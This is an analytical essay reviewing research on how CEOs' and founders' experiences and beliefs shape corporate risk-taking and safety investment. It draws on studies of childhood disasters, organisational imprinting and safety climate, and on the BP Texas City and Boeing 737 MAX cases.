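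The clearest result in *Military CEOs* is that CEOs' military service was associated with a reduction in the likelihood of corporate fraud equal to 70% of the average rate. This might matter for safety because an honest CEO would not falsify inspection records, but an honest CEO could still delay buying safety equipment.

### Earlier jobs at firms in trouble

*Looking in the Rearview Mirror* (Dittmar and Duchin, 2016) examines experiences much closer to the CEO's present work. Dittmar and Duchin traced the careers of more than 9,000 American CEOs and CFOs and used bankruptcies, bond ratings, falls in cash flow and share returns to identify whether a previous employer had run into financial trouble. According to Goyal's (2016) digest of the paper, 23.8% of the CEOs had been through such trouble. Their firms had 7% to 13% less debt, held 5% to 12% more cash and spent 5% to 10% less on capital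 investment than firms run by other CEOs.

The effect was stronger when the trouble was recent and at poorly governed firms, where boards presumably did less to restrain the CEO. Good experiences made hardly any difference. Adam and colleagues found the reverse among gold miners, who became bolder after gains but no more cautious after losses. Perhaps people more readily blame bad luck for a losing bet on gold than for the near collapse of their employer.

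Dittmar said in a University of Michigan release, *Corporate hoarding of cash has roots in CEO's past* (2013), that "managers' experiences change their beliefs and preferences for taking risk". The release describes an earlier version of the study, in which investors valued an extra dollar of cash at these firms 10 to 16 cents less than at comparable firms. This suggests the CEOs were holding more cash than their firms needed.

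But financial caution would not necessarily protect Ruiz's neighbours. The valves are a capital investment that would use $30 million of cash, so a CEO made cautious by a past bankruptcy might be especially reluctant to buy them. Schoar and Zuo (2011), in *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, found similar caution in CEOs who had started their careers during a recession. These CEOs borrowed less, but they also invested less and cut costs more. They had become CEOs sooner than others and at smaller firms, so the recession may have affected which jobs they got as well as how they behaved in them.

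### Disasters in childhood

In all these studies, researchers looked for an effect in one direction. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn’t kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, asked whether the direction depends on how bad the experience was. They found the birth counties of 1,508 American-born CEOs who led S&P 1500 companies between 1992 and 2012, and collected records of earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes, floods, fires and other disasters since 1900.

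For each CEO, Bernile and colleagues calculated the share of the population in the CEO's county that disasters killed while the CEO was aged 5 to 15. About a third of the CEOs had no fatal disaster in their county during those years. The researchers classed the tenth with the highest death rates as severely exposed and everyone in between as moderately exposed. They then compared CEOs of the same firm, controlling for the year, the CEO's year and state of birth, and the county's long-run disaster risk.

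| Outcome | Average | Moderate exposure, compared with none | Severe exposure, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 25.4% | 3.3 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Cash as a share of assets | About 11% | 1.2 points lower | 2.2 points higher |
| Chance of attempting an acquisition in a year | 30% | 6.1 points higher | 8.1 points lower |
| Yearly volatility of the share price | 35.1% | 3.7 points higher | 3.6 points lower |

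Moderate exposure was associated with more risk-taking on every measure, and severe exposure with less. A researcher who recorded only whether a CEO had lived through a fatal disaster would have missed this difference. For example, the debt ratio was 3.3 points higher with moderate exposure and 3.5 points lower with severe exposure. If 60% of CEOs had moderate exposure and 10% had severe exposure, the average effect of exposure would be (0.6 × 3.3 − 0.1 × 3.5) / 0.7, or 2.3 points. The researcher would have concluded that disasters make leaders bolder, which would be wrong for the one in seven exposed CEOs whose exposure was severe.

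The differences are large for a childhood experience, but they would not help much in forecasting one firm's debt. With the same group sizes, exposure would account for only about 1.5% of the variation in debt ratios, which have a standard deviation of 18.2 points.

Some of the other estimates look too big. Bernile and colleagues estimate that the yearly chance of bankruptcy differed by about two percentage points between the moderate and severe groups, when the average chance was 1%. The moderate group made up more than half the sample, so even if no firm in the severe group ever failed, a 2% rate in the moderate group would by itself push the average above 1%. Other differences between the groups could offset some of that, but the estimate still seems too large.

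### Learning that disasters are survivable

Bernile and colleagues suggest that children who live through a disaster without seeing extreme harm become less sensitive to the bad consequences of risk, while those who see extreme harm become more sensitive. They did not question any of the CEOs, so this explanation of the CEOs' thinking is a guess. It is plausible because people can learn from an accident both how often accidents happen and how much damage they do.

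Suppose Olsen accepts the consultancy's 39% chance of a rupture within ten years and thinks a rupture would cost the firm and its neighbours $150 million. The expected loss is about $59 million. He then sees a tank rupture at another plant, which hurts nobody and costs $30 million in total. He might raise his estimate of the chance to 60% but cut his estimate of the damage to $30 million. The expected loss would then fall to $18 million, and he would decide not to buy the valves. If the rupture had killed several people, he might have raised both estimates.

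Adults seem to draw similar lessons. Researchers who followed company directors through bankruptcies found that the directors' other firms took more risk afterwards, mainly when the bankruptcy had been short and cheap. They think the directors had lowered their estimates of the cost of financial distress. Being close to danger therefore doesn't necessarily make a leader careful, and one who has come through several minor accidents may be less willing to pay for precautions than one who has only read about such accidents.

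### Families, boards and promotion

A firm cannot have caused its CEO's childhood disaster, but the matching problem remains because it can choose a CEO whose attitudes already fit its plans. Writing about their study in 2016, Bernile and colleagues advised boards to consider candidates' early experiences when judging whether a future CEO's attitudes suit the company. If boards hire for attitude, even without knowing about the disaster, a firm that already wants to borrow more will tend to hire from the moderate group.

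Bernile and colleagues tried to address this by studying CEO changes whose timing the board had probably not chosen. Of the 678 changes in their sample, 85 met this condition and had enough data, and only 41 of those brought in a CEO from a different risk group. Debt ratios rose by 2 percentage points more after a change to a bolder CEO than after a change to a more cautious one, with a t-statistic of 1.81, just under the usual threshold of about 2. The differences in acquisitions and share price volatility were statistically significant, but the difference in cash was not. Boards still chose the successors, as Bernile and colleagues acknowledge.

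Rau, who co-wrote the disaster study, later criticized such research more broadly. *Toxic Biases in CEO Selection* (Rau, Wu and Ieong, 2025) cites both the Depression study and the disaster study as examples of work that may confuse the effects of an event with those of family background. Parents who tolerate risk may choose to live where disasters are common, and rich parents can shield their children from hardship. The disaster study's controls for county risk partly address the first problem but do little about the second.

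Rau and colleagues studied CEOs whose mothers had lived in counties with heavily polluted sites during pregnancy. Most families did not know about the danger, and medical research links exposure to such pollution before birth to impulsive behaviour. Companies were more likely to promote these managers to CEO from within than to hire them from outside, and their firms then borrowed more and made more acquisitions in unrelated industries. These patterns reversed after such CEOs died suddenly.

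Promotion itself may favour risk-takers. Suppose five managers compete for the top job. Four of them reliably earn 10% on their projects, while Olsen's projects earn 25% or lose 5% with equal probability. His average is also 10%, but he has the best results half the time, compared with one time in five if all the managers had an equal chance. A board that promotes the best performer will therefore often choose a risk-taker and attribute his results to skill.

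This kind of selection doesn't seem to have changed how common childhood disasters are among CEOs. About 67% of Bernile and colleagues' sample had lived in a county with a fatal disaster, compared with 68% of the American population over a typical ten years. The similar rates are reassuring, but the exposed people who became CEOs may still have differed from exposed people in general.

### Many events to choose from

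Researchers can choose from many life events. Besides the ones above, they have tested outbreaks of disease, pilot's licences and marriage. Veter (2026), in *CEO influence on strategic decisions and firm outcomes*, found that firms grew faster under married CEOs and more slowly under CEOs with children. If researchers tested 20 events that had no effect, each against one outcome, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If they published only that result, it would look like a real effect.

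Another problem is that psychologists can explain equally well why hardship might make people cautious or confident, so researchers can account for either result after seeing it. The prediction that the effect reverses as hardship becomes more severe is more specific, and Bernile and colleagues found this reversal across several outcomes. But a firm that borrows heavily and keeps little cash also tends to have a volatile share price and a poor credit rating, so the results for these outcomes don't independently confirm the prediction.

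Bernile and colleagues tested their method by giving every CEO a random birth county and repeating the analysis 500 times. About 5% of the results from these random assignments were statistically significant, as expected by chance. The method itself is therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern they found, but the test doesn't show how many other life events researchers tried and did not report.

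### Recent retests

The best way to address these doubts is to test the same event again on new data. In *CEOs’ early-life disaster experiences and corporate hedging activities*, Li, Sun and Zeng (2026) used a similar measure of childhood disasters for CEOs of 1,191 American firms between 1993 and 2020. They examined whether the firms used derivatives to protect themselves against changes in interest rates, exchange rates or commodity prices.

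Li and colleagues found that firms whose CEOs had been through a disaster between the ages of 5 and 15 had about 2.4 times the odds of using interest rate or currency derivatives. For a firm that would otherwise have had a 69% chance of using them, the sample average, that implies a chance of about 84%. CFOs' childhood disasters had no significant effect. The study also tested for a reversal at higher exposure and did not find one. Hedging became more common as exposure increased, and the number of deaths made no significant difference.

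This counts against the 2017 finding but does not refute it, partly because whether a firm uses derivatives is a different outcome from how much it borrows. The two teams also seem to have counted disasters very differently. Li and colleagues classed the CEO as exposed to any disaster in only 21.5% of their yearly observations, while Bernile and colleagues found that about two-thirds of CEOs had been exposed to a fatal one. If the newer data mostly capture major disasters, the greater caution fits the older study's results for the severe group, but the lack of any link with deaths still does not fit them.

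Other retests are only indirectly relevant. Golden and Kohlbeck (2020), in *Financial Reporting Consequences of CEOs’ Early-life Exposure to Disasters and Violent Crime*, found that the relationship between this exposure and the quality of firms' financial reports also changed direction with severity. But Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial style*, tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's results on executives who switch firms and found generally weaker effects, which casts some doubt on the wider idea that leaders bring a personal style from one firm to the next. PsyPost's *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk taking* describes a preregistered study of ordinary people that replicated part of an earlier result on childhood poverty and adult risk-taking, but with effects too small to matter much in practice.

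### From an experience to a belief

Even a reliable effect of childhood experience would be weak evidence about a CEO's beliefs. Bernile and colleagues did not know whether the CEOs had lived in their birth counties as children or what they saw there. They found a reliable date and place of birth for only 2,102 of the 6,804 CEOs they started with. The results were stronger when they included only CEOs who had obtained their Social Security number in the state where they were born, as we would expect if birth county is a noisy but meaningful proxy for childhood experience.

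A childhood disaster can affect a corporate budget only through several steps. The child has to notice it and draw a lesson, the lesson has to last for decades and apply to business, and the adult has to be free to act on it. With only three steps, each with a correlation of 0.5, and no other connection between the disaster and the budget, the overall correlation would be 0.5³, or about 0.13. Malmendier and colleagues also allow that experiences may change preferences rather than beliefs. For example, a CEO who grew up in the Depression might avoid debt because they think a crash is likely or because they hate owing money.

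Most of the outcomes are also financial, so none of these results shows that a leader who holds plenty of cash will spend it on preventing accidents. Liao, Nguyen and Truong's *CEO's Early-life Experience of Disasters and Corporate Environmental Performance* is an exception, linking CEOs' early experience of disasters to fewer environmental incidents. But general caution may explain that link, as it may in Busch and colleagues' work on natural hazards and climate policy.

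## Founders' lasting influence on their companies

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed in 1965 that organisations tend to keep features from the time of their founding, which later researchers called the imprinting hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a firm's safety budget may depend on what its founder believed decades ago as well as what its present CEO believes.

Marquis and Tilcsik's 2013 review of this research defines imprinting by three criteria. The company goes through a sensitive period, usually its founding, when it is unusually open to influence. It takes on features that fit the conditions of that time, and it keeps them after those conditions have changed significantly. Suppose Ruiz founded her chemical firm just after a rival's tank had killed several people. Customers and lenders asked about safety, so she hired three inspectors and let them shut down any tank.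 If the inspectors still have that power twenty years later, when nobody asks about tank safety any more, their power is an imprint. If they have it because a regulator requires it, present conditions are enough to explain it.

### What carries an imprint

An imprint lasts only if something in the company preserves it. Early hires can preserve it, because Ruiz's first inspectors will tend to recruit people who think as they do. Job designs can too. If every tank needs an inspector's signature, a finance director can't easily override the inspector. A charter may commit the firm to its founder's aims, and employees may tell newcomers about the day Ruiz stopped production over a cracked weld. Investors who bought shares because the firm was careful may elect directors who want to keep it that way.

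Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, traced several of these carriers at the German optical instrument maker Zeiss from 1846 to 1990. Carl Zeiss insisted on precise manufacturing and wanted to design microscopes from scientific principles rather than by trial and error. His partner, the physicist Ernst Abbe, worked out the theory that made this possible. Becker found that early decisions, teaching, personal example and formal rules turned the two men's ideas into lasting features of the firm.

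Zeiss lost its patents and technical drawings in the Second World War and then split into eastern and western companies. The US Army had taken 77 of its most important staff west, where they rebuilt parts of the old organisation, so people can evidently carry an imprint without the documents. But Becker chose Zeiss because its features had lasted so long, which makes the case better evidence of how imprints survive than of how often they do.

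According to Demel's *In Good Company?*, Abbe also transferred Zeiss and its partner company Schott to a foundation in 1889 and wrote his personal values into its governance. A foundation can own a company indefinitely, whereas a founder's voting control ends when the founder sells the shares or dies.

### Employment models in Silicon Valley

The most detailed evidence on how often founders' ideas last comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton ran from the mid-1990s. They studied young Silicon Valley firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology. The project included only firms with at least ten employees, and nearly all were ten years old or younger. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton 2001) describes 173 of these firms, typically six years old.

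Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind". They asked the current CEO the same question about the present. The researchers then coded each answer on three points: what would keep employees at the firm, how it would choose them, and how it would coordinate their work. The options allowed 36 combinations, but many of the answers clustered around five:

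| Model | Why employees stay | Basis for hiring | Coordination | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and culture | 34% |
| Commitment | Sense of belonging | Cultural fit | Colleagues and culture | 13% |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 11% |
| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for the task | Direct supervision | 7% |
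| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 6% |

The other 30% of founders described something that fitted none of the five.

These models describe how a founder meant to run a workforce, not beliefs about danger or concern for outsiders. They could still affect safety spending by influencing who has a say in it. In an autocracy, Ruiz would decide alone about the valves, but in a star firm she might have to satisfy engineers she needed to keep. In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan had already used the first 100 firms to examine how founders' models shaped the later development of personnel management.

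### How often firms kept the founder's model

Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compared the two sets of answers at 156 firms. At 94 of them (60%), the CEO described the same type of model as the founder. Given how common each type was, about 30% would have matched by chance. The 60% figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because all the unusual combinations were counted as one type. About half of the firms had changed on at least one of the three points.

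Founders' models often changed when someone else took over. In the subset of firms with data on staff turnover, 57% of those still led by a founder had kept the model on all three points, compared with 23% of those led by someone else. But only 40% of the firms with a new leader had changed two or more points, so most had kept at least two of the three. Hannan and colleagues counted 60 firms, out of 156, that had hired a CEO from outside. A similar share of these, 18 firms (30%), had kept the founder's model unchanged.

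The matching problem applies here as well, since a board may replace the founder in order to drop the founder's model.

### The cost of changing it

If a founder's model were only talk, employees would hardly notice when it changed. Baron and colleagues tested this with yearly staff turnover at 101 of the firms, which averaged 13%. Their simplest model was:

√turnover = 2.594 + 0.660 × number of points changed

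Squaring the result gives a predicted turnover of 6.7% for a firm that changed nothing and 20.9% for one that changed all three points, a difference of about 14 percentage points. *Labor Pains* understates the difference as 3.9 points because it squares 3 × 0.660 by itself. Controlling for the firm's age, size, industry and financing hardly changed the coefficient.

Long-serving staff seem to have left in the greatest numbers. For each element of the model that had changed, the share of employees with at least five years' service was nearly 5 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5 points higher. Baron and colleagues consider this result exploratory, but if it holds, changing the model also leads many of the people who would have preserved the old one to leave.

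The researchers did not know when each firm changed its model, so high turnover might have led to the change rather than resulted from it. They offer one piece of evidence against this: turnover was higher in years when a firm changed its CEO, but most of that difference disappeared once they accounted for changes in the model. Employees seem to have reacted more to the new model than to the new CEO.

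The order of events is clearer in the later study, because Hannan and colleagues recorded the models first, then followed the firms until June 2001. Changing the model roughly tripled a firm's risk of failure at any given time, while hiring an outside CEO without changing the model had no appreciable effect. But firms already in trouble may have been more likely to change their model, and the estimate is based on only 28 failures.

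Some of the results for particular models are weaker than they look. None of the 11 firms with a commitment founder failed, but even if each had the 18% chance of failure found across all the firms, all 11 would survive about one time in nine (0.82^11).

### Growth and a stock listing

Hannan and colleagues cite an earlier finding from the project that the founder's original model predicted how heavily a firm was staffed with managers and administrators years later, while the current CEO's model did not. An outsider trying to understand how the firm worked would therefore have learned more by asking about its origins than by asking the current CEO.

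Investors can weaken an imprint as well as preserve it. Firms whose CEOs favoured bureaucracy were more likely to be backed by venture capital, and had been backed for longer. Baron and colleagues explain that venture capitalists often help young firms to formalise their management, and may insist on changes when a firm is doing badly.

The project provides less evidence on whether a founder's ideas survive a stock listing, because the researchers measured each firm's model only before the listings they followed. They could still test whether an earlier change mattered after the listing. Among 42 firms that went public, the market value of those that had changed the model without hiring an outside CEO grew about 5% a month more slowly. Hannan and colleagues calculate that after three years a firm with a stable model would be worth 5.8 times as much as one that had changed. This estimate is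 hard to believe, and it comes from a small sample.

Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) reported that a new leader temporarily slowed share price growth. But in the paper's own estimates, the effect of an outside CEO alone is small and not statistically significant.

Going public can also remove a goal that united the early staff. One founder told the interviewers that everyone had worked for six years to take the company public, and that management was now looking for a new goal to replace it.

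### Founder-CEOs and social performance

Employment models are only loosely related to spending on outsiders. *A Multi-Level Perspective on the Role of Top Management Characteristics* (Ahrens, 2026) is more relevant because it treats founder status as one of several possible influences on ESG performance. The dissertation draws on agency theory, which holds that managers pursue their own interests unless owners watch them, and stewardship theory, which holds that many managers identify with their organisation and want to serve it.

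Each theory gives founders a reason to differ from hired CEOs, but the reasons conflict. If Ruiz owns 15% of her firm, $10 million of spending on its neighbours costs her $1.5 million, while a hired CEO with 0.1% of the shares would lose $10,000. But Ruiz may think of the firm as her life's work and care more than a hired CEO about what the neighbours say of it.

Comparing ESG scores would not easily settle the matter, because founder-led firms tend to be younger, and a young firm may not yet have the written policies and committees that the scores reward.

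### Survivors, choices and fading imprints

Researchers can only interview the founders of firms that still exist. The Stanford sample included only firms that had survived and grown to ten employees, and it over-sampled larger and younger firms, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Studies of listed companies are even more selective. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* cites an estimate that only six in a million ideas for a high-tech business become public companies.

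Studying only surviving firms can overstate how often founders' models last, because changing the model seems to make failure more likely. Suppose 50 firms keep their founder's model and 50 change it, and 10% of the first group and 30% of the second fail before researchers study them. The researchers will find 45 firms that kept the model and 35 that changed it, and conclude that 56% of founders' models last when the true figure is 50%.

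Founders also choose their industry and their staff. In the Stanford sample, 42% of the firms in medical technology and research began with a star model, compared with under 2% of the other firms. A biotechnology firm that still has a star model after eight years may have kept it because of its founder's influence, or because it needs scientists who expect to be treated as they were at a university. *The company they keep* (Burton, 2001) therefore treats the founder's model as something that itself needs explaining. Similarly, a founder who worries about accidents might avoid the chemical business, and researchers would then attribute the firm's clean record to its industry.

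Imprints also fade at different speeds, even within one company. *From armed roots to airline routes in South America* examines airlines founded between 1919 and 1984 and argues that relationships with founding partners left them with a capability that improved operations and helped them expand abroad, but also a reputation that raised national security concerns and held expansion back. These two imprints lasted for different lengths of time and responded differently when the founding partner's situation changed.

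An imprint can also persist while its form and function change. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) found this in *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, a study of a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. The staff passed on the original imprint, and new leadership then reworked it. At Ruiz's firm, for example, the inspectors might keep their power to shut down tanks but come to use it mainly to protect output.

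Because imprinting has so many possible outcomes, it is easy to call any long-standing feature of a company an imprint. A 2015 review, *What's Past Is Prologue*, argues that fragmented theory and evidence have blurred researchers' understanding of what imprinting is and how it works. *Historicizing Imprinting* claims only that founding characteristics survive growth and changes of management "in some cases".

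### When the founder's own beliefs change

Whatever preserves an imprint after a founder leaves can also preserve it after a founder has a change of mind. Suppose Ruiz built a firm that spends 4% of its budget on safety because she thought the tanks were dangerous. She now thinks 2% would be enough. The inspectors resist, the charter mentions safety, and some customers chose the firm for its record, so she can close only a fifth of the remaining gap each year. The budget after t years is then:

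safety share = 2% + 2% × 0.8^t

After three years the firm still spends 3.0%, and after ten years 2.2%. An outsider who relied on what Ruiz says today would underestimate the firm's spending for most of that time. If Olsen had founded a firm with no inspectors and later became alarmed, the outsider would overestimate its spending, because Olsen would need time to hire people and give them authority.

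Founders do seem to change their views. Even among the Stanford firms that a founder still ran, 43% had changed the model on at least one point, although at some of them a different co-founder may have answered each question. A founder who changes course may also lose more employees than a newcomer would. Baron and colleagues found signs that changing the model raised turnover most under the firm's first CEO, and they suggest that employees had made their original, unwritten bargain with that person. Ruiz might therefore keep the inspectors even after she stops believing in them.

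A founder's early statements are most useful for a forecast while the people and arrangements that put them into practice are still in place. An outsider could check whether the first inspectors still work at the firm, whether they can still shut down a tank, and who has bought shares since. Documents from the founding years are better evidence of the original belief than a founder's memory. The Stanford researchers had to rely on memory, and they acknowledge that some founders may have adjusted the story to fit what the firm became.

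## Leadership and safety in hazardous industries

Ruiz's inspectors are worth keeping only if they prevent accidents. Most research on executives measures outcomes less directly related to accidents, such as ratings, emissions or debt. Researchers who study refineries, building sites and hospitals look at safety itself by asking workers how they behave, counting injuries, or reconstructing what went wrong before a disaster. But few of them study chief executives, and they usually use "leadership" to mean the conduct of supervisors and plant managers.

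### Safety climate

Safety climate is employees' shared view of how much priority their managers really give to safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea in 1980, using a questionnaire for production workers at 20 Israeli factories. Inspectors judged safety programmes more effective at factories with higher climate scores. Workers' views of management's attitude to safety were among the most important parts of the score.

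A leader's stated belief about safety can differ greatly from the safety climate. Suppose a manager tells his staff that safety comes first, then praises a foreman who skipped an inspection to finish an order. His workers will learn more from the praise than from the statement, and safety climate questionnaires are designed to measure what they learned.

Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined 90 studies. Some compared individual workers, and others averaged the answers within a work group or site and compared the groups. These are some of the correlations, after correction for unreliable measurement:

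| What workers rated | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership in general (individuals) | 0.31 | −0.16 |
| Management's commitment to safety (individuals) | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Management's commitment to safety (groups) | 0.51 | −0.36 |
| Overall safety climate (individuals) | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Overall safety climate (groups) | 0.51 | −0.39 |

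Safety climate accounts for about 15% of the variation in accidents between groups (0.39²), while an individual's rating of a leader accounts for less than 3% of the variation between workers. Group averages probably predict accidents better because they cancel out individual moods and because a group's accident count depends less on one person's bad luck. But the group figures come from small samples, and the figure for management's commitment and accidents is based on only 80 groups from three studies.

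### When the same workers rate everything

In most of the studies of individuals, the same person rated both the managers and the safety outcome. Of the outcome measures that Christian and colleagues compared for individual safety climate, 92% were workers' own reports. A worker who is unhappy with the job may rate the boss, the equipment and everyone's behaviour poorly. If mood accounts for 30% of the variation in each of two ratings, one of leadership and one of safe behaviour, they will have a correlation of 0.30 even if leadership has no effect. The observed correlation between leadership and safe behaviour was 0.31.

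Shared mood does not explain the whole link between climate and injuries, because climate also correlates with injuries in medical and government records. The correlations with injuries are weaker than those with behaviour, as we would expect if mood played a part. But the correlations with recorded injuries are stronger than those with injuries that workers reported themselves, which is the reverse of what mood would predict. At the group level, the figures were −0.42 for recorded injuries and −0.21 for self-reported ones, though only two studies contributed to the −0.21, so this gap may be chance. For individuals, the figures were −0.20 and −0.13.

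Official records have a different fault, which is underreporting. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office cited evidence that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. If workers hide more injuries where the climate is bad, the worst sites will look safer than they are, and the recorded correlation between climate and injuries will be too weak.

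Most of the 90 studies measured climate and safety at about the same time, so the correlations may partly reflect injuries lowering workers' opinion of their managers, as well as poor management causing injuries. Christian and colleagues did not separate injuries that happened before the survey from those that happened after it, so their results don't show how well climate predicts future accidents.

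Newer reviews are larger but do not solve this problem. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leadership styles on safety performance in risky workplaces*, combined 102 studies with 107,109 participants. They found that 13 leadership styles were associated with better safety performance and four with worse. Transformational leadership, in which leaders inspire people with a shared purpose, contributed most. But the review excluded injury rates and used only workers' reports of their own behaviour. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Safety Leadership on Safety Participation of Employee*, found that safety climate accounted for part of the link between this kind of leadership and workers' voluntary safety efforts, such as helping colleagues. Researchers in the field accept that cause and effect remain uncertain, and *Enhancing hospital safety*, a survey that found a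 strong relationship between climate and safety performance, includes the same caveat.

### Trials with supervisors

Field experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers change what managers do and measure whether safety improves. In a trial that Zohar published in 2002, researchers repeatedly asked workers at an equipment maintenance centre about their recent contacts with their supervisors. Each week the supervisors and their own managers learned how often those contacts had concerned safety. Christian and colleagues' review lists 33 work groups from this study. Supervisors who received the feedback talked about safety more, their groups had fewer minor injuries, and more workers wore earplugs, while habits in the control groups did not change.

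In a study published in 2010, a Danish team led by Pete Kines tried something similar on building sites. They coached the foremen of two work gangs and gave them feedback every two weeks, while three other gangs carried on as usual. At the start, workers said that safety came up in 6% to 16% of their conversations with the foreman. The share rose 4.6-fold in the two coached gangs combined, though most of the increase came from one of them. The proportion of railings, walkways and similar features that observers found in a safe condition rose by 7% in one coached gang and 12% in the other. With only five gangs, a single energetic foreman could account for much of the result.

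Zohar and Polachek (2014) randomly assigned supervisors to an experimental or a control group. Over 12 weeks, supervisors in the experimental group had two feedback sessions, based on reports from seven to nine of their workers about their most recent conversation with the supervisor. Their teams' safety climate improved, as did scores in safety audits that did not rely on the workers' answers. Neither changed in the control group.

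These trials are small, but unlike the surveys, they support the causal claim that supervisors can affect safety by changing what they talk about and check. The trials did not try to change how dangerous supervisors thought the work was, and supervisors also learned from the feedback that they were being monitored. None of the researchers assigned chief executives at random, and boards seem very unlikely to agree to that.

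### Frequent small accidents and rare large ones

The trials measured minor injuries, earplugs and railings because these change quickly enough to study. A trial of tank ruptures would have to be very large, because a firm with ten tanks like Ruiz's can expect only one rupture every 20 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a programme that halved the risk, researchers would need about 940 firm-years in each group, for example by following 94 firms with the programme and 94 without it for ten years.

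Managers have the same difficulty in judging their own plants. Ruiz might have ten minor injuries a year and see them fall to seven after she puts in better handrails. But she will have no tank ruptures in 95% of years at the present risk, and none in 90% of years if the risk doubles, so she will learn almost nothing about the risk of a rupture by looking only at accident counts.

Engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns fires, explosions and releases of dangerous materials, and depends on factors including corrosion, alarms and relief valve design. A company can improve one while the other gets worse. This is also a reason for caution about the conflicting studies of overconfident executives, because the injury and accident records they used consist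 mostly of smaller events.

### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while faulty instruments showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people in or near office trailers, some of which were as close as 121 feet to the equipment, and injured 180 others.

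The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, traced the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery partly to spending decisions. After BP took over the refinery in its 1999 merger with Amoco, a senior executive in London told BP's refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. Texas City came close to that target, and in a single year it cut the capital budget for safe operation and legal compliance by $33 million, or 45%. It also reduced its central training staff from 28 to eight and the number of operators at the control board from two to one. In 2003, it gave the remaining operator a third unit to run (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007, summary of findings).

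BP's managers had plenty of warning. A 2002 study found serious concerns about a major accident, and that same year the refinery turned down a proposal to connect the vent stack to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. Three major accidents in 2004 killed three people. Late that year, executives asked for another 25% cut. The refinery's head argued that this was too deep but got less than half of it restored, although the refinery had just made more than $1 billion in profit.

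In late 2004 he also commissioned consultants to survey 1,080 employees about safety. They reported that his commitment was strong but "undermined by the lack of resources to address severe hazards". Employees were unusually afraid of a catastrophe. The site's 2005 business plan listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". An outsider interviewing the refinery's head at the time would have found that he knew about the danger, said so, and was asking for money. The interview would have been a poor guide to the budget, because people above him decided much of it.

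In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting executive that the rate of recordable injuries was the "best ever". But leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Executives considered intervening but decided not to because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety so far in 2005 might be the best ever, and praised efforts that had helped raise everyone's bonuses.

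At the Chemical Safety Board's request, BP also set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable. BP had a goal of "no accidents, no harm to people" but no senior leader dedicated to process safety in its refining business.

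The two inquiries reached different findings about spending. The Chemical Safety Board found that cost-cutting and failure to invest had impaired safety at Texas City. The Baker panel found that BP had not always provided adequate resources, but said it didn't have enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs. These findings are compatible, since executives can underfund a safety programme without intending to. The panel's terms of reference also excluded assigning blame, so we shouldn't take its caution about BP's motives as clearing the company.

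BP's chief executive, John Browne, was one of the first heads of an oil company to call publicly for action on climate change. According to MarketWatch (2007), the panel thought that comparable leadership from him on process safety would probably have made the refineries safer. His concern about climate change evidently did not carry over to process safety, which makes the case especially relevant to predictions based on leaders' beliefs.

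The five BP refineries the panel examined had the same chief executive but different safety cultures. The panel found a very positive and trusting environment at Cherry Point, in Washington state, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. All five, however, had significant weaknesses in process safety. Much of what workers experienced must have depended on local managers and each site's history, which a study of the chief executive would miss.

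### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software that Boeing had added to the new model repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. Boeing listed safety among its corporate values. Fatal crashes had become so rare that an airline could operate for years without one, even if a manufacturer took shortcuts.

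The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had affected decisions about the aircraft's cost, schedule and pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave its managers a reason to play down the new software. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work on the regulator's behalf said they had felt undue pressure.

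In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the plane, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes, but the line kept running. The crashes resulted mainly from the software's design, so stopping the line might not have prevented them. But Pierson's warning, like many at Texas City, went to someone who was also responsible for production.

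### Hindsight

Accident inquiries contain far more detail than surveys, but investigators already know the outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who were told the outcome of an event judged that outcome to have been more likely than people who weren't told did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. An investigator who knows that a tower exploded will find it hard to see a memo about the tower as one of thousands that managers received.

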